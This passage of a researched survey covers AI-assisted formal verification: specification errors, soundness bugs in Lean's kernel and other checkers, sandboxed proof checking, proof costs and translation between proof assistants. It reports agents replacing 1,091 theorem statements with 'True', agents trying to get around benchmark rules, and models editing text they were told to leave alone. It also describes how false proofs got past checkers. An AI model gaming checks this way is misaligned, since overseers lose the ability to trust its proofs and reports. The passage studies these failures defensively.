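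The standard RISC-V tests exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it in its next release. Compilers rarely produce such jumps, so the practical effect may have been small, though an attacker might have used one to crash the prover. Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem's assumptions and conclusion and check them against the RISC-V specification, which uncovered the contradictory assumptions and the wrong load sizes. Gunton credits Succinct with publishing many of its assumptions, but considers parts of the announcement significantly misleading.

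### Where people spent their time

Succinct also used Claude to check VEIL, its method for adding privacy to cryptographic proofs. VEIL relied on about 30 pages of new arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that people spent one to two times as long on the formalization as on writing the paper, whereas even experts often need ten times as long without AI.

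Claude wrote the proofs with little help. Most of the human work went into the definitions and theorem statements, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Claude repeatedly confused the order of "for every" and "there is". "For every lock, there is a key that opens it" is much weaker than "there is a key that opens every lock", but the two look similar in symbols. Claude also defined attackers who knew less than a real attacker would, and Lean would have accepted a proof of security against those weaker attackers.

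The team found most of these problems only after Claude built a page showing the English statements next to the Lean code. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions and statements by hand and leave only the proofs to AI. The formalization also revealed an error in the paper, which claimed a slightly stronger form of privacy than one of the protocols provides. Succinct was describing work on its own product, but the account fits the SP1 review, where the faults Lean could not detect were in the assumptions and specifications.

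### Human review

Reading a specification is the most direct way to compare it with what somebody meant, but people are not reliably good at it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether formal rules would keep a simulated player safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the rules, which made them better at recognising valid ones and worse at spotting faulty ones. A reviewer with that tendency could easily approve "in order, with the same set of elements" as a definition of sorting.

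The experiment tested one notation, and its designers thought that training and a clearer presentation might help. But expertise does not remove the problem. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean. Even so, *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that AI provers' attempts at the problems mainly reveal mistakes in the formal statements.

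AI reviewers miss errors too. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) found that an AI judge overlooked 26% of the faulty specifications that their tests had caught.

### Using existing tests

Those tests check a specification directly against examples. Agarwal and colleagues turned specifications for the verifier Verus into programs that accept or reject a given input and output, then ran these programs on cases from Codeforces, a programming competition website. A good specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. For the sorting program, the input [3, 1, 3] with the wrong output [1, 3] would expose the faulty definition more directly than any test without duplicates.

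The best model wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of 581 problems. Newer models may do better, but the rate fell as the team added tests, so a small set of tests makes specifications look better than they are. Some of the most useful tests were inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs.

Developers could also derive the specification from tests they already have. For *FVSpec*, Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) collected 7,413 property-based tests, written for the Hypothesis library, from public Python projects. AI agents translated 2,623 of them into Lean, producing 9,415 specifications because many tests had several versions. On the team's rough measure of how well the translations preserved the tests' structure, the median score was 0.65 out of 1. In 41% of the specifications, a placeholder replaces the program, so a proof would show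 little about the real code.

A translated theorem can also be true but describe something else. One of the Python tests concerned a collection of public alerts, in which a new alert replaces any earlier one with the same reference, and a cancellation deletes an alert. The agent didn't have the code for this collection and replaced it with a simple list that only grows. The resulting theorem states that adding a series of alerts one by one produces a list of those alerts. The theorem scored 0.75 because it is true, even though it doesn't describe the real collection.

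Anthropic and Theorem avoided this risk in their work on open-source libraries by proving properties of the compiled tests themselves, so nobody had to rewrite the tests in another language.

Deriving a specification from the program it is supposed to check is riskier. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that some specifications models wrote for faulty programs would have let those programs pass verification. In more than half of these cases, the bug had misled the model, and the specification was not merely too weak. For GPT-5.5, the share was 82%.

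### Trying to prove the opposite

If a formal statement is false, an automatic prover may be able to refute it. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a mathematical physics project that submitted 220 statements to the prover Aristotle. Aristotle proved 111 and disproved 28, in a median of 29 minutes per disproof. Some of the 28 lacked a necessary assumption, and others had unusual counterexamples. Correcting and resubmitting these statements was the project's main way of finding errors in the formalization.

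This method cannot detect a statement that is true but too weak. For example, a correct sorting program returns a list in order with the same set of elements, so the prover could not refute a statement that says only that.

A specification also fails when its assumptions are impossible to meet. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI translators of mathematics. A translator received the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). It declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became a true theorem. *FaithformBench* reports that all four specialised translators tested often turned invalid steps into valid ones in some way, while general-purpose models did so much less.

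A prover can look for such cases by trying to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. This would have exposed the empty theorem about SP1. A contradiction may still exist even if the prover doesn't find one.

### Planting bugs

Another way to test a specification is to put a bug into the program and see whether verification fails, as Google DeepMind did with two old bugs in Signal. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) automates this for Dafny by making 40 kinds of small change to a program. If a changed version still passes verification, either the change made no difference to the results or the specification is too weak to exclude it. In tests on 794 real programs, a manual check of some of the changes that passed verification found five weak specifications.

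*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) removed much of the manual work by running the original and changed programs on generated inputs. If both pass verification but give different outputs, the specification is definitely weak. One program in the study calculates how many more rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too long. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also passed verification. With one existing rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program correctly returns 462.

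Researchers studied 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks and found 3,323 of them weak. In one benchmark's single-procedure files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. The labels were unreliable, though these benchmarks may not be typical of carefully reviewed software.

DafnyCert can also prove that a specification is strong, meaning that it allows exactly one output for each input. It uses Dafny to prove, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input always return the same output. The final sorting specification for numbers has this property, unlike the version with "same set of elements".

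A specification that requires numbers in descending order is strong because it allows exactly one output for each input, but it is still wrong if the user wanted ascending order. A weaker specification may be exactly right, such as one that lets a route planner return any of several equally short routes.

### Comparing independent formalizations

If several models, or several attempts by one model, produce equivalent specifications, an accidental error is less likely. But models often make the same mistakes. Dai and colleagues asked a model to specify a program that finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and returns −1 if there is no such place. Out of 30 attempts, five gave the correct specification. Eight gave the same wrong one, which allowed −1 even when such a place existed, so choosing the most common answer would have selected a wrong specification.

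To make the model less likely to repeat a mistake, the team built two small formal languages for each task. Both could express the model's earlier attempts, but they used different building blocks, so the model couldn't simply copy the structure of one answer into the other. The method accepted a specification only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent.

Dai and colleagues tested the accepted specifications on buggy programs, excluding specifications that rejected correct answers. The remaining specifications caught 98.6% of the bugs on one benchmark and 96.2% on another, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best competing method.

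CLEVER's scoring also compares two formalizations, and Sosso and colleagues found that this comparison exposed more faults than trying to prove programs correct. But agreement didn't guarantee that a specification was right. Three model-written specifications matched a faulty reference because they contained the same mistake, and two others matched only because no program could satisfy either them or the reference.

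Two specifications can disagree even when neither contains a mistake. On 13 problems, the reference was sound but none of Claude's specifications matched it because Claude had interpreted the English differently. For example, one problem was to find a root of a polynomial, and the reference accepted an approximate root while Claude's version required an exact one. Software can show the user where two versions differ, but the user has to choose between them.

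### What "formally verified" should mean

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the computer scientist Alperen Keles (2026) wants people to name the properties they have proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified". Keles argues that the phrase used to be safer because proofs took so much work. Researchers staked their reputations on the results, experts reviewed them and other people built on them, so readers could assume that nobody had spent years proving something trivial. AI has made proofs easy enough to produce that readers can no longer assume this.

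Keles trusts a bug report more than a claim of verification. Anyone can confirm a bug by rerunning the input that triggered it, but a proof covers every case only if its definitions and model are right.

Tolmach and Klaus, who write for Runtime Verification, stress that formalizing software can find bugs even without a full specification. They cite Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who had Claude formalize the company's toolkit for building agents and got 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs. Runtime Verification sells verification, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but Tolmach and Klaus also warn against relying on proofs about models that nobody has checked. In one example, researchers asked Claude to specify how Etcd, a distributed database, keeps its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the published description of a general protocol, which passed every check but had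 little to do with Etcd's code.

The two positions are compatible. A developer can confirm a suspected bug by running the program, so even an unreviewed specification can help find bugs. A claim that a certain kind of bug is absent needs much more care, because an error in the specification can make the claim false. Under Keles's rule, Succinct could have announced that Lean proofs covered single steps of 51 RISC-V instructions under stated assumptions. Readers would then have known that the other instructions, and how the steps fit together, still needed testing and review.

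## Can the proof checker be trusted when nobody reads the proof?

Mathematicians usually come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it in their own words and use the result. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that proofs about programs could never come to be believed this way. It described such proofs as long but shallow, so nobody would explain one to a colleague or sketch it on a napkin, and people would have to accept them on faith or not at all.

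The three computer scientists imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would still not know how safe the program was, or what would happen outside the limits of its design. They thought nobody would ever see that message for a real system, because every large program contains mistakes. They were wrong about that, as the verified software of Paris Metro line 14 and the verified seL4 kernel show, but their question about unread proofs has become more pressing. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs average about 750,000 lines per test program, far more than anyone will read.

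The paper was controversial from the start. Leslie Lamport replied that year in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but set up a false choice between engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts with unrealistic hopes for it. He conceded that there were quite a few such enthusiasts. Forty years later, someone still objected to including the paper in a collection of classics, saying it overstated its case, as Lipton recalls in *a polemical overreach* (2019).

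### A small kernel instead of readers

The usual reply is that people need to examine only the small kernel that checks every proof. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described then applies to the checker instead of to each proof. Programmers read its code, write their own versions and notice when something goes wrong. Many people have reason to do this, since more than 9,000 projects on GitHub depend on Lean, according to a June 2026 presentation by Lean's developers.

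Human readers also miss errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but nobody could discredit either one until a third group's work supported the Americans. De Millo and colleagues used cases such as these to argue that a proof alone doesn't settle a question. The cases also support machine checking, because a sound checker would have rejected each wrong proof at its faulty step if somebody had managed to formalize it.

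Ivan Gavran revisited the paper's arguments in an August 2026 essay. According to Aktagon Signals' summary, *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), Gavran agrees that communities build trust in proofs but does not see this as a reason to abandon verification. The claim that automatic verification was out of reach was plausible in 1979, but AI has since weakened it. Gavran thinks the paper's strongest point is that reliability also requires peer review, reuse of good designs, several layers of defence and sensible spending.

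Gavran seems too quick to dismiss the worry that a "VERIFIED" stamp would make programmers understand less and neglect other defences. Gavran's reason is that the worry assumes the worst about programmers. But when Succinct announced proofs for 62 processor instructions, it took somebody going through the Lean files for outsiders to learn that only 51 were complete and correct.

A false proof got past two checkers less than eight months after Kleppmann wrote, in December 2025, that sneaking an invalid proof past the checker is "virtually impossible" because the checker is small and has itself been verified.

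### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure, starting from any positive whole number, eventually leads to 1. The procedure halves a number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in each checker.

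In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' report on the bug. The kernel has to check each new data type that users define, but for one kind of definition it dropped some parts before checking them, so a malformed expression could go unnoticed. Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because the front end, which processes what users write, does check those parts. Only a program that passed its definitions directly to the kernel could trigger it. The rules of Lean's logic were sound, but the code that applied them had a bug.

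Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but its older version lacked a different check. Jeremy Chen had reported that fault, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug became known. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair to Lean, suggests that both bugs were found at about the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

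Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) registered the fault as a security vulnerability with a severity of 6.8 out of 10. People were exposed if they built a stranger's Lean project or imported a malicious library.

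Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original developer, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found them in Isabelle and many other systems, and that a new one could turn up tomorrow. Researchers using Claude found seven kernel bugs in Rocq, which checked Anthropic and Theorem's proofs.

### Three more routes to a false theorem

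The Collatz bug was one of several in Lean that summer. Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) describe three more ways to prove a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three with the company's internal models. The repairs first reached users on 21 August in Lean 4.33.1 (2026).

The first fault was in how the kernel reused the results of earlier comparisons. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal without comparing them. Its comparison method sometimes fails to detect that two expressions are equal, so whether it treated A and C as equal could depend on which comparisons it had made first. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different false proofs.

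In the second case, the kernel had to check whether an expression was a proposition. It classified malformed expressions as non-propositions instead of rejecting them, and then skipped a safeguard that applies only to propositions.

The third fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean programs run. A 32-bit counter could overflow, like the midpoint sum in binary search, and the resulting memory corruption could make the kernel accept a false proof.

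The other checkers shared some of these faults.

| Fault in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean, a checker written in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on a definition (Collatz) | Not affected | Affected |
| Comparison that depended on earlier ones | Rejects both false proofs | No published result |
| Malformed expression not rejected | Affected | Probably not affected |
| Memory counter that could overflow | Not affected | Uses the same runtime |

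All three of Selsam's routes need deliberately constructed input, so they matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source but matter little to a mathematician who compiles only their own work.

Lean's developers repaired the faults and also made the kernel check the rules it generates itself, which it had previously accepted without checking. They also began to require a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Earlier versions contain bugs that can, in rare cases, make Lean produce wrong results, and Lean's portable Linux releases had used one of those versions. So a kernel of a few thousand lines can depend on a lot of other code.

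Lean's notes on version 4.33.0 (2026) list five soundness bugs, including the Collatz one, and a sixth possible one. Together with Selsam's three, that makes at least eight known faults repaired between 22 July and 21 August. Not all of these faults were new, and a burst of discoveries is unsurprising when AI models search code that people had previously examined by hand. The burst alone can't show how many faults are left, but if the same models keep searching and find fewer and fewer, that will be good evidence that the kernel has improved.

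### A contradiction from compiled code

Some false proofs pass the checker even when the kernel has no bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a Lean "proof" of the theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot, whereas Anthropic's formalization has 13 million lines.

Lean can calculate a result by having its kernel follow the logical definitions or, if the user chooses, by running compiled code, which is faster. The two methods gave different answers on unusual input for one function that extracts part of a text. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and used one method to prove that the result was empty and the other to prove that it was not.

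The trick is easy to detect, because a Lean proof that relies on compiled code needs an extra axiom that the code's result is correct. Lean lists this axiom for the Fermat proof, along with the usual three. According to the log that Andrew Sutherland of MIT published, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only the usual three, so it can't depend on a mistake of this kind. But checking the list of axioms doesn't protect against a kernel bug. The false proof that exploited the Collatz bug needed no extra axiom.

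### Checking in a separate process

Lean's documentation distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An honest author wants a valid proof but may make mistakes, including in the programs that help build it. A malicious author tries to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system.

AI-written proofs don't fit neatly into either group, because a model trained to produce proofs that pass the checker may learn to exploit a bug even though nobody wanted it to. In the Vero trials, for instance, 14% of the best agent's failures came from attempts to get around the rules. In a May 2025 discussion prompted by a bug involving DeepSeek's AI, Rute (2025) classed AI-generated proofs as adversarial, along with proofs submitted for prize money, and wrote that it was hard to know how to check them properly. It is safer to treat an AI's proof like one from a stranger.

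A proof that nobody has read is risky because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean builds the proof. If the kernel runs in the same process, a hostile program can interfere with it directly. Lean 4.32.1 (2026) fixed a kernel bug of this type, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers noted that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug made little practical difference.

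Comparator, a tool for judging Lean proofs, separates building a proof from checking it. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, which marks students' homework, uses Comparator to rebuild each proof in a sandbox that limits what the proof's own programs can do. Comparator then exports the result as data and has Lean's kernel check it. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, users can also check the exported proof with nanoda, a second checker.

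In Reservoir's *lean eval*, a set of benchmark problems, Lean's kernel and nanoda both check the solution, and Comparator also checks that the solver's theorem proves the statement in a trusted file.

Separation would have stopped many of the summer's false proofs, but not all. Of the five definite soundness bugs in version 4.33.0's list, three did not affect people who used Comparator. The other two, including the Collatz bug, did affect them because the malformed part was in the exported proof. The kernel failed in the same way when it read that data in a clean process, so only a different kernel could help.

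### How much does a second checker add?

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts a given bad proof with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both accept it is

p × p = p².

If p is one in 1,000, then p² is one in a million. Without independence, the chance is

p × q,

where q is the probability that the second checker accepts a bad proof that the first has already accepted. If q is one in ten, both checkers fail once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as with independent mistakes. If the second checker is an exact copy of the first, q is 1 and the copy adds nothing.

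Programmers who write checkers for the same logic can easily make the same mistakes. Nanoda also accepted the false proof based on the malformed expression, although Bailey wrote the checker separately and in another language. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its author carried over that part of the official kernel's design.

The Collatz disproof, by contrast, got past two checkers because it was built to trigger a bug in each. The two bugs were unrelated, so an honest mistake would have been very unlikely to trigger both. But anyone who knows of one bug in each checker can try to combine them, and p² can't be used to estimate the chance of success.

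Even a blind search can defeat two independent checkers if it is long enough. Suppose an AI makes k separate attempts, each with probability p² of getting past both. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p²)ᵏ.

If p² is one in a million, the chance of at least one success in a million attempts is about 63%. An AI that learns from its failures could do better.

A second checker still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs a fault in the version of each checker in use. The Collatz disproof worked only with an outdated nanoda. Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026) therefore advise people who check possibly malicious proofs to keep both Lean and nanoda up to date. Each additional checker also helps to find bugs, since a proof that one checker accepts and another rejects points to a fault in one of the checkers.

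Anyone with a complete record can also recheck an old proof after the developers have repaired the checkers, so a false proof that passes today may fail later. This helps people who rely on a mathematical result more than it helps a company that has already let an agent install software because the proof passed.

### Proving the kernel correct

People can also verify the checker itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a complete checker for Lean that is written in Lean, so people can state and prove theorems about its code. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro has proved parts of it correct.

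A finished proof would cover every input, including ones that attackers construct. The step with the Collatz bug accepted definitions that the rules forbid, so an attempt to prove it correct should have failed. But lean4lean's proof was incomplete, and the checker had the bug. Kleppmann's description of the checker as "itself verified" therefore goes beyond what Carneiro had established for Lean.

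Even a complete proof that the checker is correct would rest on assumptions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logical system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so the proof would have to assume that Lean's rules are sound. Some program would also have to check the proof. ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that anyone who runs an external checker also trusts the compiler or interpreter for the checker's language. A verified kernel would remove mistakes in applying the rules, such as the Collatz bug and the first two of Selsam's faults, but it would not by itself rule out faults in the runtime underneath, such as the overflowing memory counter.

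### What 105 million tests found in lean-zip

Faults in the runtime can also affect programs that people have verified in Lean. Lean-zip is a version of the widely used compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems establishes that, for any data d smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(d)) = d.

Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this equation, but lean-zip's proofs cover the main parts of the compression format as well.

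In April 2026, Gopinathan used Claude to look for bugs in the verified program, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog kirancodes. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which ran the program more than 105 million times, and wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on past attacks on zlib.

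The tests found no memory faults in the verified code. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, called the code one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed. Ordinary compression libraries written in C have a long history of such faults, so the result is impressive, although fuzzing can't show that none remain.

Claude did find two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. It tried to reserve as much memory as the file listed for its contents, without checking that number, so a tiny file with a false size could crash the program. An ordinary unzip program first checks the listed size against the file's real size. A theorem requiring the same check would have exposed the mistake.

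The other bug was in Lean's runtime. When it calculated how much memory to reserve for an array, the sum could overflow, so it reserved far too little and then wrote past the end. This affected every version of Lean up to then, and potentially any Lean program that stores data in such arrays. Proving more theorems about lean-zip would not have exposed the bug, because the faulty code was in C++ and every proof about a compiled Lean program assumes that this code works.

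## What keeps theorem provers from everyday use on large systems?

AI is removing some obstacles to the everyday use of theorem provers much faster than others. Agents can already repair many broken proofs, but there is little sign that companies have become more willing to pay for proofs. The table ranks the main obstacles by how quickly AI is removing them, fastest first.

| Obstacle | How far it is giving way in late 2026 |
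|---|---|
| Proofs that break when tools or code change | Agents repair many of them if the specification stays the same |
| The price of writing proofs | About a dollar each for small tasks, but larger projects often remain unfinished |
| Proofs tied to one proof assistant | Agents have moved a whole verified compiler, though nobody has proved the copy faithful |
| Scarce expertise | One expert can direct far more work, but must still make sure the statements are right |
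| Getting existing code into a prover | Tools handle simple code, with gaps and version clashes |
| Rival definitions of the same language | People can bridge them case by case, but few have |
| Concurrent programs | Very little evidence |
| Weak incentives to pay for proofs | Little sign of change |

### Proofs that stop working

A correct program can stop passing verification even if nobody has changed it. Verifiers such as SPARK rely on solvers that search for a proof until they find one or run out of time, and a new version of a solver may search in a different order. Suppose the old version proved an overflow check in 5 seconds, with a limit of 60. The new version tries other facts first and would need 90 seconds, so it reaches the limit without a proof. SPARK reports the check as unproved, and the developer can't tell from that alone whether the code is wrong.

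In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes returning to some memory-copying code that Ochem had proved correct in SPARK about seven years earlier. The proof no longer passed with the latest prover. Fixing the proof would have taken several days, which was hard to justify for code already known to be correct. An AI agent repaired it in about an hour with a few hints, and most of that time was spent running the prover rather than the AI model. The agent then simplified the proof so that the time limit could be cut from 600 seconds to 120.

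Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK, and the code already contained much of the reasoning the agent needed. But other researchers have also had good results. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of using language models to repair 12 broken Isabelle proofs. Of 180 attempts, 138 produced a valid repair. Isabelle accepted six more, but in those the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. All six came from setups that let the model edit the whole file. Letting it edit only the proof prevented such changes and reduced the number of valid repairs only slightly, to 29 in 36 attempts, compared with 31 in the corresponding setup without that restriction.

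Reorganising a program can also break its proof. A developer might move the calculation (lo + hi)/2 into a separate function called mid. The program still does the same thing, but a proof that relies on finding the original expression fails. Adding a step that replaces mid with its definition may be enough to fix the proof. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring* (2026), predefined repairs that change a single name fixed 109 of the 139 broken proofs they were tried on. AI-written proofs also survived changes more often than the reference proofs did, at 43% compared with 11% among proofs of 10 to 30 lines.

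A new requirement can make the old argument false, which is harder to repair. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) concerns a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. The existing proof relied on the invariant that old objects never point to newer ones, which holds if data never change after they are created. The developers wanted to let programs overwrite data, which would break that invariant. An AI agent helped repair the proof, but people supervised it and had already begun the redesign.

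Practitioners worried about maintaining proofs before AI agents could do much of that work. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), which draws on interviews with 30 practitioners, reports that proof maintenance, poor control over automation and awkward tools were underexplored obstacles, alongside the familiar need for expertise.

### What a proof costs in money and machine time

Proofs about small programs have become cheap. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of the AI models used by their system, CoCo-Prover. The system proved all 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark for $245 with GPT-5.6-Terra, or about $1.30 each, and for $80 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, or 42 cents each.

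The way a system organises its work greatly affects the price of a proof. In one task, Yao and colleagues asked four systems, all using GPT-5.6-Terra, to prove that if a program writes the numbers from 0 to n separated by spaces, splitting the text at the spaces gives the numbers back.

| System | Result | Total cost | Cost of rereading earlier text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo-Prover | Proved | $2.36 | $0.53 | 47 minutes |
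| Codex | Proved | $8.67 | $6.67 | 43 minutes |
| Humanize | Proved | $10.74 | $5.94 | 76 minutes |
| Ax-Prover-Base | Failed | $5.48 | $0.02 | 115 minutes |

Codex and Humanize found proofs much like CoCo-Prover's, but at each step they sent the model a growing record of their work. CoCo-Prover gives each agent only the goal it is working on and the facts relevant to that goal.

It also looks for lemmas that several proofs can share. Suppose a direct proof costs a, a lemma costs b, and each proof costs a further d once the lemma is available. For K theorems, the lemma saves money if

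b + Kd < Ka.

A lemma that costs more than it saves on one theorem can still be worth proving if other theorems use it. For example, if proving each of two theorems directly costs $5, and a $6 lemma makes the rest of both proofs free, the lemma reduces the total cost from $10 to $6. When Yao and colleagues turned off the search for shared lemmas in a test on 30 problems, costs rose by 42% and the system failed on three problems it had previously solved.

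Verifying large projects is still expensive and uncertain. Yao and colleagues allowed up to $60 and eight hours for each of the 43 projects in the Vero benchmark, and their best run completed the proofs for 26. The dollar figure excludes the cost of the people who write the specifications and the computers that check the proofs. The team ran 12 attempts at a time on a machine with 256 GB of memory, or about 21 GB each.

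Better models can't eliminate checking time, because the checker still has to process every step. In Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026), the model had to recompile a complete Rocq file after every fix, which made repairs slow. Ordinary engineering can reduce checking time. In *ITPEval* (2026), Wu, George and Anandkumar cut the time for 16 small files from 472 seconds to 7 by keeping Isabelle loaded between files.

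### Moving proofs between proof assistants

A theorem in Lean's library is no direct use to someone working in Isabelle, even if both libraries cover the same mathematics. With n proof assistants, translating in every direction takes

n(n − 1)

separate translators, or 90 for ten systems. If every system can translate to and from a common language, 2n are enough, or 20 for ten systems. Dedukti is a common language of this kind. Its users can describe the rules of different logics in it and then check proofs from each. Assaf's *Mixing HOL and Coq in Dedukti* (2015) combined results from two proof assistants to prove new ones. *Dedukti* (2023) reports translations of libraries from several systems, and points out that checking a proof in Dedukti also provides an independent audit of the original.

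The difficulty is partly that the logics differ. In Rocq, a type can depend on a number, so there is a type of lists with exactly n entries. HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simpler logic, has no such types, so its users describe n-dimensional space indirectly. Every type in HOL Light must also have at least one member, while types in Rocq can be empty.

A theorem translated mechanically from one prover to another still uses the first prover's definitions. For example, a HOL Light theorem about real numbers becomes a Rocq theorem about a copy of HOL Light's real numbers. To make it useful, somebody has to prove that Rocq's own real numbers satisfy the same defining properties and then substitute them, a process called alignment. Libraries can also define the same term differently. HOL Light measures the vector (3, 4) by its ordinary length, 5, whereas the Rocq library in question uses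 the largest entry, 4, so a theorem transferred with the wrong measure would make a different claim.

In *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*, Blanqui and Gontard (2026) used Dedukti to bring more than 20,000 HOL Light theorems into Rocq. The alignments required about 8,000 lines of proof. Many theorems duplicate existing Rocq results, but some were new, including a standard test for whether an infinite series converges.

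HOL Light records even trivial steps explicitly, so the translated proofs of its main analysis library fill 91 GB. Rocq originally needed 21 hours to check them, and now needs several days because every file also loads a large Rocq library. The published package therefore contains only definitions, statements, and a script for regenerating and checking the proofs. The alignments work only in Rocq, so a Lean version would need new ones. Translating from Rocq to HOL Light is much harder, because nobody has a general method for removing types that depend on values.

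Lean's large library makes it an attractive source of proofs to translate. Blanqui and Vaishnav (2026), in *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti*, describe the first translation of a large part of Lean's logic into Dedukti. The translation is meant to cover all of Lean when combined with an existing tool that first rewrites Lean proofs in a simpler form. Rocq users would still need alignments before they could use the results comfortably. Blanqui and Vaishnav also note that most older tools for translating directly between two systems are no longer maintained.

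AI models could translate proofs directly between systems, without a common language. Wu and colleagues asked five models to translate between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light in a single attempt. The best model translated 29.1% of the statements, and the best rate for complete proofs was 10.5%. The models did much worse on proofs from real libraries than on self-contained ones. Even a translation that the target system accepts may differ in meaning from the original. In one test, an automatic check could confirm only 54% of the accepted Lean statements as equivalent to the reference versions. The check can miss equivalent statements, so some of the rest may also have been correct.

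Agents that can read error messages and try again do far better. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed agents that rebuilt the core of the CompCert compiler in Lean in August and September 2026. The agents wrote about 392,000 lines of Lean and proved all 4,908 theorems and other obligations on the project's list. The recorded work used 83.5 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. That would cost about $37,000 at the prices Yao and colleagues give for GPT-5.6-Terra, though the team used other models and some sessions went unrecorded.

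The first audit found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove. The files had still compiled. The team therefore used about 59% of the recorded tokens to review and repair definitions and statements, mostly before the agents worked on the bulk of the proofs. Two faults were still missed. In one, a theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two conditions, which agents noticed when they found a counterexample.

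Nobody has proved that the Lean version is equivalent to the original. The team compiled about 18,800 programs with both and got identical intermediate code at each of nine stages. This is strong evidence that those stages do the same thing in both versions, but it can't show that the Lean definition of C matches the Rocq one. The team relied on reviews by other agents for that.

The port may already have some practical value. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time each in Lean and Rocq to make compiled programs run faster while preserving the correctness theorem. On 29 test programs, the Lean version's output ran in 11.7% less time than the original compiler's, and the improved Rocq version's output ran in 2.3% less. But the Lean compiler took about twice as long to compile, and a single trial in each system can't establish that Lean caused the larger speedup. There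 are also now two versions of CompCert to maintain.

### Scarce expertise

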